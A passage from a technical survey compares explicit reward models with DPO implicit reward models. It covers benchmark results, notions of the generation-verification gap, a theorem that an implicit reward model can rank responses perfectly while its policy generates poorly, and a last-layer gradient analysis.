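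Classifiers ranked highest among open models. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0, while the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 DPO scored 76.1. The difference was most consistent on the older preference datasets, where the leading classifiers scored between 71 and 75 and the DPO models among the top twenty scored between 48 and 56, about chance. Some classifiers on the leaderboard had trained on data from these datasets. But the Starling classifiers had not, and the larger one scored 71.4, so training on this data cannot fully explain the difference.

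DPO models did better than classifiers on some of the trickiest questions. In one set of 134 pairs, the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different question. Two DPO models, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and Tülu 2 DPO 13B, ranked 84% and 72% of these pairs correctly. Two classifiers, UltraRM-13B and Starling-RM-34B, scored 49% and 31%, which means that Starling-RM-34B usually gave a higher score to the answer to the wrong question. Not all classifiers did this badly, since ArmoRM scored 68%, but the results show that which kind of model ranks responses better can depend on the test.

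Lambert and colleagues also scored DPO models without their reference policy. Accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points for all 14 models they tested. The losses were largest on safety and on the hard chat questions, while reasoning scores either barely changed or improved.

This is compatible with the results of Swamy and colleagues, whose reference-free models ranked better than DPO, because they left out the reference during training as well as testing. Their models therefore learned to use the summed log-probabilities as a score. A DPO model's log-probability for a response is $\hat r/\beta$ plus the reference policy's log-probability, so dropping the reference only at test time adds that second term to the ranking, along with its bias towards short and predictable text.

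### Why leaderboard positions are weak evidence

Swamy and colleagues cite the top of the RewardBench leaderboard to support the finding that explicit reward models generalise better. But the models on the leaderboard differ in base model and preference data as well as in how they compute a score, and either of those first two factors can make a larger difference than the one Lin and colleagues measured.

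A newer version of the benchmark gives an idea of how large. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 mostly unseen prompts. Each usually has one correct and three incorrect responses, so a guess succeeds 25% of the time, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The results do not rank the two kinds against each other, because the tables contain no DPO implicit rewards. (The entries for "Tulu 8B DPO" are explicit reward models that started from a DPO-trained checkpoint.)

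In a controlled study of explicit reward models only, Malik and colleagues trained 120 models with the same loss. With the same preference data, a reward model built on the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the base model, a reward model trained on one preference dataset scored 63.7, and one trained on a combination of two scored 73.3. For one base model and dataset, scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of training passes. Points on this harder test are not directly comparable with points of pairwise accuracy, but differences of 8 to 14 points within one type make it risky to infer a difference between types from a leaderboard.

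The models also had different purposes. Developers release classifiers to rank responses, and may choose their training data with RewardBench in mind, while DPO models are usually chat models that happen to yield a score. Malik and colleagues found that results on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they take as a possible sign that developers had tuned for the first version. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

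Outside evaluators also need a DPO model's exact reference policy to compute its implicit rewards, but the developers of some models, including the Qwen chat models, did not say clearly which one they had used. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but wrong reference, accuracy fell to around chance. Any such mistake on the leaderboard would make implicit rewards look worse than they are.

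Results are more mixed when the two kinds of reward model share a base model and training data. Lin and colleagues tested their own Gemma-2B reward models on RewardBench. The explicit model led by 6.9 points when both were trained on HH-RLHF and by 5.7 points when both were trained on UltraFeedback. With Arena as the training data, the implicit model led by 3.8 points, largely because it did much better on reasoning (74% against 62%). The researchers note that some of the test categories are small.

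### The conflict over familiar data

In both controlled studies, explicit reward models usually rank unfamiliar responses better than implicit ones do, but only Swamy and colleagues find a clear advantage on familiar responses.

Some of this conflict may be noise. Lin and colleagues' nine gaps on familiar data average −0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so they are compatible with a true explicit advantage of about a point. Arena is small, and with Gemma-7B its results varied by more than 3 points between seeds. The search for settings also used only Gemma models and UltraFeedback. In the two rows with that combination, the explicit model leads by 2.7 and 2.6 points on familiar data, as Swamy and colleagues would predict. Most of the rows in which the implicit model wins come from datasets for which neither kind of model had been tuned.

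The amount of training is another likely cause. Swamy and colleagues trained the explicit model at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and both implicit kinds at $3\times10^{-7}$. They also used batches of 64 pairs for the explicit model and 128 for the others, so the explicit model had twice as many updates, each at ten times the learning rate. They report that a low rate made DPO perform significantly better, but they seem to mean as a policy, since they describe tuning DPO hard to make the comparison of trained policies fair. The best learning rate for training a model to write summaries may be too low for training it to rank them.

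The search by Lin and colleagues suggests that too little training hurts an implicit model more than an explicit one. With one pass over the data, when the learning rate was cut from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$, the explicit model lost 0.3 points and the implicit model lost between 0.9 and 1.9, depending on $\beta$. If Pythia behaves the same way, the training settings explain part of the gap on familiar summaries. They probably don't explain all of it, because the explicit model was ahead at every shared schedule in that search. Retraining the three Pythia reward models, with each learning rate chosen for ranking accuracy, would show how much of the gap remains.

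The low rate cannot account for the drop from the reference-free model to DPO, because both used it. But $\beta$ was 1/53 for the reference-free model and 0.05 for DPO, so the two differed in reward scale as well as in whether they used a reference. The harm that Swamy and colleagues attribute to the reference could therefore partly be due to scale.

The base models and tasks differed too. Swamy and colleagues used one narrow task and a starting model already fine-tuned on it. Lin and colleagues used general chat models, newer than Pythia, and broader data. On familiar data, their explicit model scored on average 1.1 points higher than the implicit one with Gemma-2B and 1.0 points lower with Gemma-7B. Stronger base models might help the implicit kind more, but three base models are too few to establish a trend, and neither study tested a model larger than about 7 billion parameters.

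Swamy and colleagues suggest that explicit reward models rank unfamiliar responses better because they rank familiar ones better, since classifiers that do better on the data they trained for often do better elsewhere. That cannot explain the results for the Gemma-7B models trained on HH-RLHF, where the implicit model was 3.6 points better on that dataset but 2.0 points worse on the others. Both gaps were larger than the variation between seeds.

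## What it means for verification to be easier than generation

According to the verification claim, explicit reward models rank responses better because judging a response is easier than producing one. "Easier" could mean that judging takes less computation, that it takes fewer examples to learn, or that a particular language model is better at judging than at producing. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for all of these, but a task can have one gap without the others.

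### Less computation

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once and uses only existing links. To check a proposed trip through 20 points, a computer goes through the points in order and looks up 20 links. Finding a trip is much harder. There are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible orders, and although good algorithms avoid trying them all, the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the number of points.

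Problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) form the class NP. Those it can also solve in polynomial time form the class P. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, there is no fast general method for finding Hamiltonian cycles. Swamy and colleagues trace the idea to a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly the work of finding a proof must grow as the proof gets longer.

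A computational gap describes what happens as problems get larger, so it may mean little at a fixed size. Sudoku is NP-hard if the grid can be any size, but only 288 completed 4×4 grids obey the rules, and a computer can solve a 4×4 puzzle by comparing it with each of them.

The computational notion also assumes that someone has already written the checking program. A reward model has to infer the rule from preference pairs, which can be hard even if the rule is short. Suppose responses are strings of 100 bits, and raters prefer strings with an even number of ones in a secret set of positions. A program that knows the set can check a string in one pass, and a hundred pairs contain enough information to work out the set by algebra. But a guess that is wrong about just one position ranks random pairs no better than chance. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal that it is getting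 closer, and it usually fails on such rules when the set is large. By contrast, Razin and colleagues trained small language models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly from preference pairs.

### Fewer examples

The statistical notion comes from research on learning by observation. A robot that watches an expert can copy the expert's choices directly, or it can infer what the expert is trying to achieve and then plan how to achieve it. The second approach is called inverse reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues attribute the classic argument for it to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), who held that the reward is often much simpler than the policy that maximises it. When the reward is simpler, it should take fewer examples to learn than the policy.

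Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. To learn the reward, a learner needs only some comparisons in which a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall is preferred to another route. Learning the policy directly requires examples that determine the best direction at every cell.

A standard bound from learning theory shows how large the difference could be. To estimate the error rates of $N$ candidate rules, all to within $\epsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

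$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

independent examples. Take a maze of 100 cells with known walls. If the reward is simply "reach the goal", there are 100 candidates, one for each cell. A policy that picks one of four directions in each cell has $4^{100}$ candidates. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 415 examples for the reward and about 7,100 for the policy. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and an example of a good route is not the same kind of thing as an example of a good move, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

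The maze has a negligible computational gap, because once the goal is known, a simple search finds the shortest route after visiting each cell at most once. By contrast, the gap for Hamiltonian cycles is computational. Someone who knows the rule needs no examples to check a cycle or look for one, but the search may take impractically long.

Ng and Russell's argument is hard to apply to language models because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, it assumes far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. If the two sets of candidates match, as in the equivalence theorems, $N$ is the same for both, and so is the bound. Such bounds also predict the behaviour of deep networks poorly. To preserve the argument, Swamy and colleagues add the assumption that training finds simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network could represent complicated ones. The statistical gap then depends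 on the training method as well as the task.

### Gains from filtering

The behavioural notion needs no theory of why judging might be easier. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, let a model produce many answers, have a verifier score them, and measure how much better the answers become when high-scoring ones get more weight. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers from generator $f$, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the same generator reweighted by the scores of verifier $g$, the gap is

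$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

In most of Song and colleagues' experiments, $f$ and $g$ are the same model, and the weight is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 correct and 12 wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 82% among the answers it keeps, so the gap is 22 points. They also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest possible gain on that prompt. If these rates held for every prompt, the relative gap would be 22 out of 40, or 55%.

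A positive gap means less than its name suggests, because it requires only that the model accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the model in the example accepted 55% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, it would be barely better than chance at judging answers, but the gap would still be 2 points. Even a perfect judge can't improve the results of a model that gives the same answer every time.

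Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no preference tuning, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each question they sampled 128 answers and asked for one verdict per answer. In one method they kept the fifth of the answers to which the model gave the highest probability of being "Correct". In another, the model wrote a short justification before a yes-or-no verdict. The results for Qwen-2, in percentage points, cover grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), factual questions (Natural Questions) and 4×4 Sudoku:

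| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: accuracy before filtering | 26.2 | 48.8 | 76.4 | 81.7 |
| Maths: gap, one-word verdict | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Maths: gap, verdict after reasoning | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Facts: accuracy before filtering | 6.5 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Facts: gap, one-word verdict | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy before filtering | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
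| Sudoku: gap, verdict after reasoning | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

One would not predict this pattern from complexity theory. All four models gain from filtering on word problems, even though checking an answer more or less means solving the problem again. A model can check a Sudoku just by looking for repeated digits and changed clues, yet the three smaller models gain nothing, while the largest nearly triples its accuracy. Size alone does not explain the Sudoku result either, since Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Llama 3 70B lost 0.8. Song and colleagues suggest that pre-training exposes models to a lot of maths checking and very little Sudoku checking, though they admit that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

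They also report that the relative gap grows with the computation spent on pre-training, at least for some verification methods. When the models give reasoned yes-or-no verdicts on the maths problems, the relative gap rises from about zero for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 22% for the largest, though it dips from 14% to 8% between the 7B and 14B models. The trend did not hold reliably for instruction-tuned models. Their conclusion that small models cannot improve themselves is also too strong. They name Qwen-2 0.5B as an example, but its gap on the maths problems is positive under seven of the eight verification settings they tried.

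When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap on the maths problems fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, even though the problems had not become easier to solve or harder to check. The behavioural gap therefore describes a model at one point in its training, and the same task can have a large gap for one model and none for another.

The definition connects to RLHF if the weight is $e^{\hat u/\beta}$, because the reweighted generator is then the soft-optimal policy from the derivation of DPO. With a trained reward model as the verifier, the gap would equal the improvement from a perfectly executed second stage. But Song and colleagues prompted their verifiers rather than training them on preference pairs, so we can't tell from their figures whether a reward takes fewer pairs to learn than a policy.

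### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Song and colleagues expected no gap on factual questions because, in their view, a model that has not learned a fact can neither state it nor check it. The gaps they measured were near zero, which is consistent with this explanation.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the sentences alone and then tested them with questions. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could supply the answer. With enough training the gap between the two abilities usually closed, although it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to recall the invented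 ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly and levelled off.

Of these measurements, this one is closest to the statistical notion, because the models needed less exposure to the same sentences to recognize facts than to recall them. It gives mixed support to the verification claim. The models learned by predicting text, which trains generation, yet they could verify the facts before they could generate them. So a model can sometimes learn the easier skill without first mastering the harder one. However, the models gave yes-or-no answers in this test, whereas an implicit reward model compares log-probabilities, which may behave differently.

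Davidson and colleagues looked for the same stages in large commercial models, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. They calculate that if two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model would accept only the right score in 70% of cases when asked to check both. That figure is 0.80 × 0.88, which assumes that the two verdicts are independent.

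Accuracy at recall and accuracy at recognition are not directly comparable either, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the correct basketball score. GPT 5.4 averages 84% on the yes-or-no questions, which is about two-thirds of the way from chance to a perfect score. Its 50% at recall is about half of the way, so recognition is still ahead, but by much less than the raw gap of 34 points.

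The models could both generate and verify answers about well-documented events, but could do neither for obscure ones. For events in between, more reasoning did not close the gap between generation and verification.

These results need not contradict those of Song and colleagues. Filtering can help only if the right answer appears among the model's own samples, whereas Davidson and colleagues put the right answer in front of the model. A model that would recognise a score but never writes it gains nothing from filtering. The two groups also used different models and different ways of asking. The near-zero gap in Song and colleagues' results therefore shows only that filtering did not help on those questions. The models may still have been able to recognise facts they could not recall.

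### Summaries and scores that need a reference

The computational notion hardly applies to a summary judged by people, because no program defines a correct summary. Davidson and colleagues call the generation-verification gap in such cases aesthetic. For example, a reader may recognise great prose without being able to write it or explain what makes it great.

Swamy and colleagues argue that summarisation has a generation-verification gap, citing how small a reward model it needs. When they used best-of-N to pick summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that a small network can represent most of what a reward model learns from these data. But the gap also depends on how large a policy has to be to write equally good summaries, which this experiment didn't measure. All the reward models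 also learned from the same preference data, which may have limited the large ones.

Some ways of scoring a summary remove the gap between verification and generation. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. A program that has the reference can compute the score quickly, but it can also get a perfect score by copying the reference. A model without the references would have to memorise the one for each prompt to compute the score exactly, and it could then generate that summary just as easily. Swamy and colleagues therefore used ROUGE-L in a later experiment as a case where two-stage training should have no advantage.

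### When judging is the harder part

A bad summary can be hard to recognise if its errors are subtle. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to pick the correct summary of a news article from a set of candidates. GPT-4 was right every time when the wrong candidates were about something else, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they contained subtle errors, while people stayed accurate.

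This was part of a wider comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each dataset had one version in which the participant wrote an answer and another in which they chose among given answers. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. The models could also answer questions about their own output incorrectly. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

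The paradox in the title is about models compared with people. It does not mean that models judge worse than they write in absolute terms. In the image experiments, models matched images to descriptions more accurately than they produced images, though less accurately than people did. The two kinds of score also measure different things, because any acceptable answer counts as a success in writing, whereas success in judging depends on how plausible the wrong options are. GPT-4 is an old model, so the 19% is weak evidence about current systems, but a reward model has the same difficulty whenever the two responses in a pair differ only in a detail.

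Davidson and colleagues found a newer example in which generation clearly does better. They taught their models an invented fact, then rewrote all the training sentences to give a different answer. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and new ones. Nothing in the training data had said that the old answer was now false. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a related mistake with the weekly music charts. They rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same position a week earlier or later.

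How hard it is to judge an answer also depends on which model wrote it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both writers and judges on about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges, which wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones. Their success at catching wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty and depended much more on the writer, because they missed far more of the errors made by strong models than of those made by weak ones. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired different models. For a fixed verifier, the gap shrank as the generator grew stronger, and for a fixed generator, it grew with the strength of the verifier.

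Filtering therefore helps weak generators most. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, their difference in accuracy shrank by 76%. With strong generators, or with very easy or very hard problems, neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-7B helped much as a filter, so GPT-4o had little advantage.

Models that solved more problems were generally better judges too. This correlation suggests that solving and checking are not wholly separate skills, but it is weak on easy problems, where even poor solvers judge well. The models judged single answers, however, while a reward model has to rank two. A judge that accepts nearly everything would do badly in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but it could still rank pairs well if it scored the better answer slightly higher.

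## Whether an implicit reward model must learn to generate

A DPO policy uses the same probabilities to generate responses and to score them. If generating is harder than scoring, and the policy must learn to generate well before its scores become reliable, then an implicit reward model should rank responses less accurately than a model that only scores them. The verification claim depends on the second of these assumptions.

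### The conjecture

Human labels are expensive, so open-source developers often train a reward model on existing comparisons, use it to label fresh responses, and find that the policy improves. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conjectured that this works because a reward model usually generalises better than a policy. One of their examples is PairRM, a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters, whose labels helped a Mistral chat model reach a 26.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat responses. But PairRM had been trained on a diverse set of preference datasets, which may explain its usefulness just as well.

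*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) has a similar central hypothesis, but limits it to cases where preference data are limited. It is therefore a hypothesis about how many examples each skill requires.

Both conjectures compare a reward model that scores responses with a policy that generates them. Razin and colleagues apply the idea to implicit reward models, which do both, and call the resulting explanation intuitive but flawed.

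### A perfect judge that rarely writes a correct answer

Their proof concerns tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta > 0$ if, for every valid prompt $x$, every correct response $y^+$ and every incorrect response $y^-$,

$$r(x, y^+) \ge r(x, y^-) + \delta$$

This standard is demanding because the incorrect responses include every other possible string. A reward model that meets it ranks every correct response above every incorrect one.

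Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of correct responses to $x$. According to Theorem 1, an implicit reward model can meet the standard even if its policy satisfies

$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The probability of a correct response is then at most a constant factor higher than under the reference policy, so it can remain tiny if it was tiny at the start.

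The proof constructs such a policy from the reference policy by multiplying the probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then dividing all the probabilities by a constant so that they sum to one. If the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the factor is $e$, about 2.72, and the constant is about 1.017. Every correct response then has an implicit reward of about 0.098 and every incorrect one about −0.002. The implicit reward model therefore ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, but its policy still answers incorrectly 97% of the time.

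The construction is the soft-optimal policy from the derivation of DPO when correct responses get a reward of $\delta$ and all others get 0. If an explicit reward model gave those scores, a perfectly executed second stage with the same $\beta$ would produce the same policy. Two-stage training would therefore also produce a policy that generates poorly, even though its reward model perfectly separates correct responses from incorrect ones.

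The idea extends to tasks with better and worse answers, such as summarisation. Dividing any bounded reward by a large positive constant keeps the responses in the same order, so the ranking is just as accurate. But the soft-optimal policy for the scaled-down reward hardly differs from the reference policy.

Corollary 1 applies the theorem to problems of increasing size. Razin and colleagues call a policy an efficient generator if its probability of a correct response shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the prompt's length. A polynomial number of samples from such a policy is enough for a good chance of a correct response. They show that if the reference policy is not an efficient generator, an implicit reward model can still be a verifier without its policy becoming an efficient generator, because a constant factor cannot make up for a probability that shrinks too fast.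 If the reference policy's probability of success halves with each unit of length and $\delta/\beta = 10$, the factor of about 22,000 offsets roughly the first 14 units, and the probability keeps halving with each unit after that.

### How large the constant can be

The factor does not depend on the prompt, but it grows exponentially with $\delta/\beta$. The table shows the construction for a reference policy that produces a correct response once in a billion tries.

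| $\delta/\beta$ | Factor | Chance of a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a billion |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 490 million | 33% |
| 30 | 11 trillion | over 99.9% |

With the default $\beta$ of 0.1, a ratio of 20 means a margin of 2. With $\beta = 0.01$, which Razin and colleagues use in their main experiments, it means a margin of 0.2. A pair with that margin has a loss of 0.60, not far below the loss of 0.69 for a tie. So at a $\beta$ this low, even a modest margin can make the upper bound useless.

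A large margin also forces the policy to generate correct responses. In any verifier with margin $\delta$, the log-ratio of every correct response exceeds that of every incorrect one by at least $\delta/\beta$. Summing the probabilities of the correct responses and of the incorrect ones shows that the odds of a correct response must rise by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The policy in the proof therefore changes as little as the margin allows. When $\delta/\beta = 30$, even this smallest change raises the probability of a correct response from one in a billion to nearly 1.

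This does not make the verification claim true, since ranking accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin. But the logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, so training tends to widen them. Theorem 1 also shows only that the policy exists, not that gradient descent will find it. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment to see what training finds.

### Training on Hamiltonian cycles

Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, the round trips introduced in the previous section. Each prompt listed the points and links of a graph. The preferred response was an ordering of the points that formed a cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that did not. To ensure that each graph had a cycle, they first linked all its points into one in random order, then added each other possible link with probability 0.2. The main experiment used graphs with 10 points, 1,000 training pairs and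 200 test pairs.

They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B for 15 passes over the data, updating all the weights. They then sampled one response from the implicit model's policy for each training and test graph. The results are averages over three random seeds:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking accuracy, test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
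| Correct cycles generated | n/a | 0 |

The implicit model's lead on the test pairs was only two to three pairs out of 200, which is too small to mean much. More importantly, it ranked almost every pair correctly even though its policy failed to generate a single correct cycle. Razin and colleagues found much the same with other learning rates, values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1, and graphs of 8 and 12 points. So, at least on this task, an implicit reward model can learn to rank responses accurately without learning to generate correct ones.

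It is less clear why the policy could not write a cycle. A graph built with the main settings contains about 11 Hamiltonian cycles on average, so a random ordering of the 10 points would be correct about once in 16,000 tries. A policy that had learned to write well-formed orderings but chose them at random would probably have scored zero on the 1,200 samples in each run. A policy that could not produce the format at all would also have scored zero. The policy may not have learned the format, because the procedure had no supervised fine-tuning stage to teach it. If so, the failure would reflect the unfamiliar format more than the difficulty of finding cycles.

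The computational gap is also small at this size, because a program could try all 181,440 distinct round trips through 10 points in moments. The task is hard for Pythia-1B because the model has to write the answer directly, without trial and error.

Judging these pairs may have been easier than verifying a cycle. If the rejected orderings were random, on average about six of their ten links were missing from the graph. A model could then rank most pairs by roughly counting valid links, even if it could not tell that an ordering with only one bad link was wrong. The verifier in Theorem 1 is stricter, because it must rank a correct cycle above every near miss and all gibberish. High accuracy on 200 pairs does not show that the trained models met this standard.

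### How a policy can judge without writing better

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one more likely. Razin and colleagues mention earlier work on cases where training lowers the implicit reward of preferred responses too. In the first section's example, the policy still gave a higher probability to the response with the lower implicit reward.

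A policy could even distinguish valid from invalid answers through the probability of the final token alone. Suppose that after listing 10 points, the reference policy ends its answer with probability 0.9, whether or not the ordering is a valid cycle. Training lowers this probability to 0.3 after an invalid ordering, but leaves it at 0.9 after a valid cycle and does not change the probabilities of the points. With $\beta = 0.1$, every valid cycle then has an implicit reward of 0 and every invalid ordering one of −0.11, so the ranking is perfect even though the policy's chance of writing a valid cycle has not changed.

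To do this, the network only has to check a finished answer, as an explicit reward model does. But making the policy less likely to stop after an invalid ordering makes it more likely to continue writing, and that probability rises from 0.1 under the reference policy to 0.7 under the new one. Those longer, incorrect answers have an implicit reward of about 0.19, higher than that of a correct cycle. A test containing only complete orderings would never expose this flaw, which is one way a model could rank such pairs perfectly and still not meet the definition in Theorem 1.

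The example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that Pythia-1B learned this trick. But it shows that the dual role is not an obstacle in itself, because the scores can improve even if the policy's writing does not.

These results are about ranking, and Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still help explain why policies trained with RLHF and DPO differ in quality, as Swamy and colleagues argue.

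### Learning from fewer comparisons

The theorem doesn't rule out a weaker version of the conjecture. An implicit reward model may not need to generate well, but it might still need more comparisons than an explicit one to reach the same accuracy. The cycle experiment can't show whether it does, because both kinds of model were nearly perfect with 1,000 training pairs, and Razin and colleagues report no runs with fewer. Training both kinds on 50, 100 and 200 pairs would be a better test.

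Singhal and colleagues come closer to testing it. In their method, D2PO, the developer collects a small number of true comparisons during training and uses them to update a judge. The judge then labels many more of the policy's own responses, and the policy trains on these labels with the DPO loss. In four synthetic tasks, they used 2,600 to 5,600 true comparisons, and the judge labeled 16,000 to 64,000 more pairs. One task was to use as many different nouns as possible in a short text, and another was to work through an arithmetic expression step by step.

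Singhal and colleagues used an explicit reward model as the default judge. They also tried a separate copy of the language model trained with DPO, which judged by its implicit reward, and the policy itself. Overall, the separate DPO copy did about as well as the explicit reward model, which is evidence against the idea that an implicit reward model is a worse judge when comparisons are scarce. Keeping the judge separate from the policy did help, but this may have nothing to do with the difficulty of generation. When the policy judged itself, it also trained on the labels it had produced, whereas the separate judges learned only from true comparisons.

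The test is indirect because it measured the reward the policy achieved, not the judge's ranking accuracy. Also, in one task the true reward was the difference between two language models' log-probabilities. An implicit reward has much the same form, so that task may have suited the DPO judge unusually well.

### Whether DPO needs a larger model

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, defends the intuition that Razin and colleagues reject. It reports that generating high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective well. It attributes the difficulty to training on the probabilities of individual tokens from a large vocabulary in which most tokens are rare. The paper is weak evidence because its abstract gives no model sizes, datasets or error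 rates for these findings, and still has a placeholder where a citation for the weaker generalisation of implicit models should be.

The capacity finding could be correct without contradicting Theorem 1, because the theorem allows any distribution over responses, however hard it is to compute. A language model writes one token at a time, so to reproduce the policy in the proof exactly, it would need to compute, at each token, how likely the reference policy is to finish correctly from there. For Hamiltonian cycles, this is at least as hard as deciding whether the points listed so far can be extended to a full cycle, which has no known fast general solution. An approximation may be good enough for ranking, as the cycle experiment suggests, but it could still require a larger network than an explicit reward model does.

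Needing a larger network is different from needing to write well, though, and lack of capacity does not explain every gap in ranking accuracy. In their main chat experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds had enough capacity to fit the 2,000 training pairs almost perfectly, with an average accuracy above 99.3%, but the implicit models still ranked new pairs less accurately. Those models may lack the capacity to fit larger datasets, such as the 340,000 pairs of UltraFeedback on which Lin and colleagues trained some of their models.

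The workshop paper also proposes removing the log-softmax from DPO's formula as a remedy. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the log-softmax turns that score into a log-probability by subtracting a term that depends on the scores of all the tokens. Raising one token's probability therefore lowers the others'. Without the log-softmax, the implicit reward is built from raw scores, which removes this link between tokens. According to the abstract, the change makes the implicit reward model more effective.

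If that result holds up, it would fit the conjecture, because the score would no longer have to be the log-probability of generating a response. But it would also fit Razin and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the softmax helps make an implicit reward sensitive to exact wording.

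## How implicit reward models depend on the exact words of a response

Razin and colleagues explain the ranking gap without reference to how hard generation is. They examine how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a response outside the pair. A reward model generalises well if the step also raises the scores of other good responses and lowers those of other bad ones. Explicit and implicit reward models differ in which other responses the step affects.

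### One training step on an explicit reward model

To keep the mathematics tractable, the analysis freezes the network that produces the hidden representations and trains only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, the last layer is the scalar head $u$, and the reward is $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ adds $\eta g\,(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l})$ to $u$, where $g = \sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$ is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ therefore changes by

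$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

The reward for a new response rises if its representation is more similar to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. The words affect the reward only through these representations. Since pre-trained representations tend to encode meaning, the effect of a training step on one response can carry over to another with the same meaning, even if the two share no words.

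### One step on an implicit reward model

The last layer of an implicit reward model is a language model's output layer, a matrix $U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of its row with the current hidden representation. Subtracting the softmax's normalising term from the logit gives the token's log-probability.

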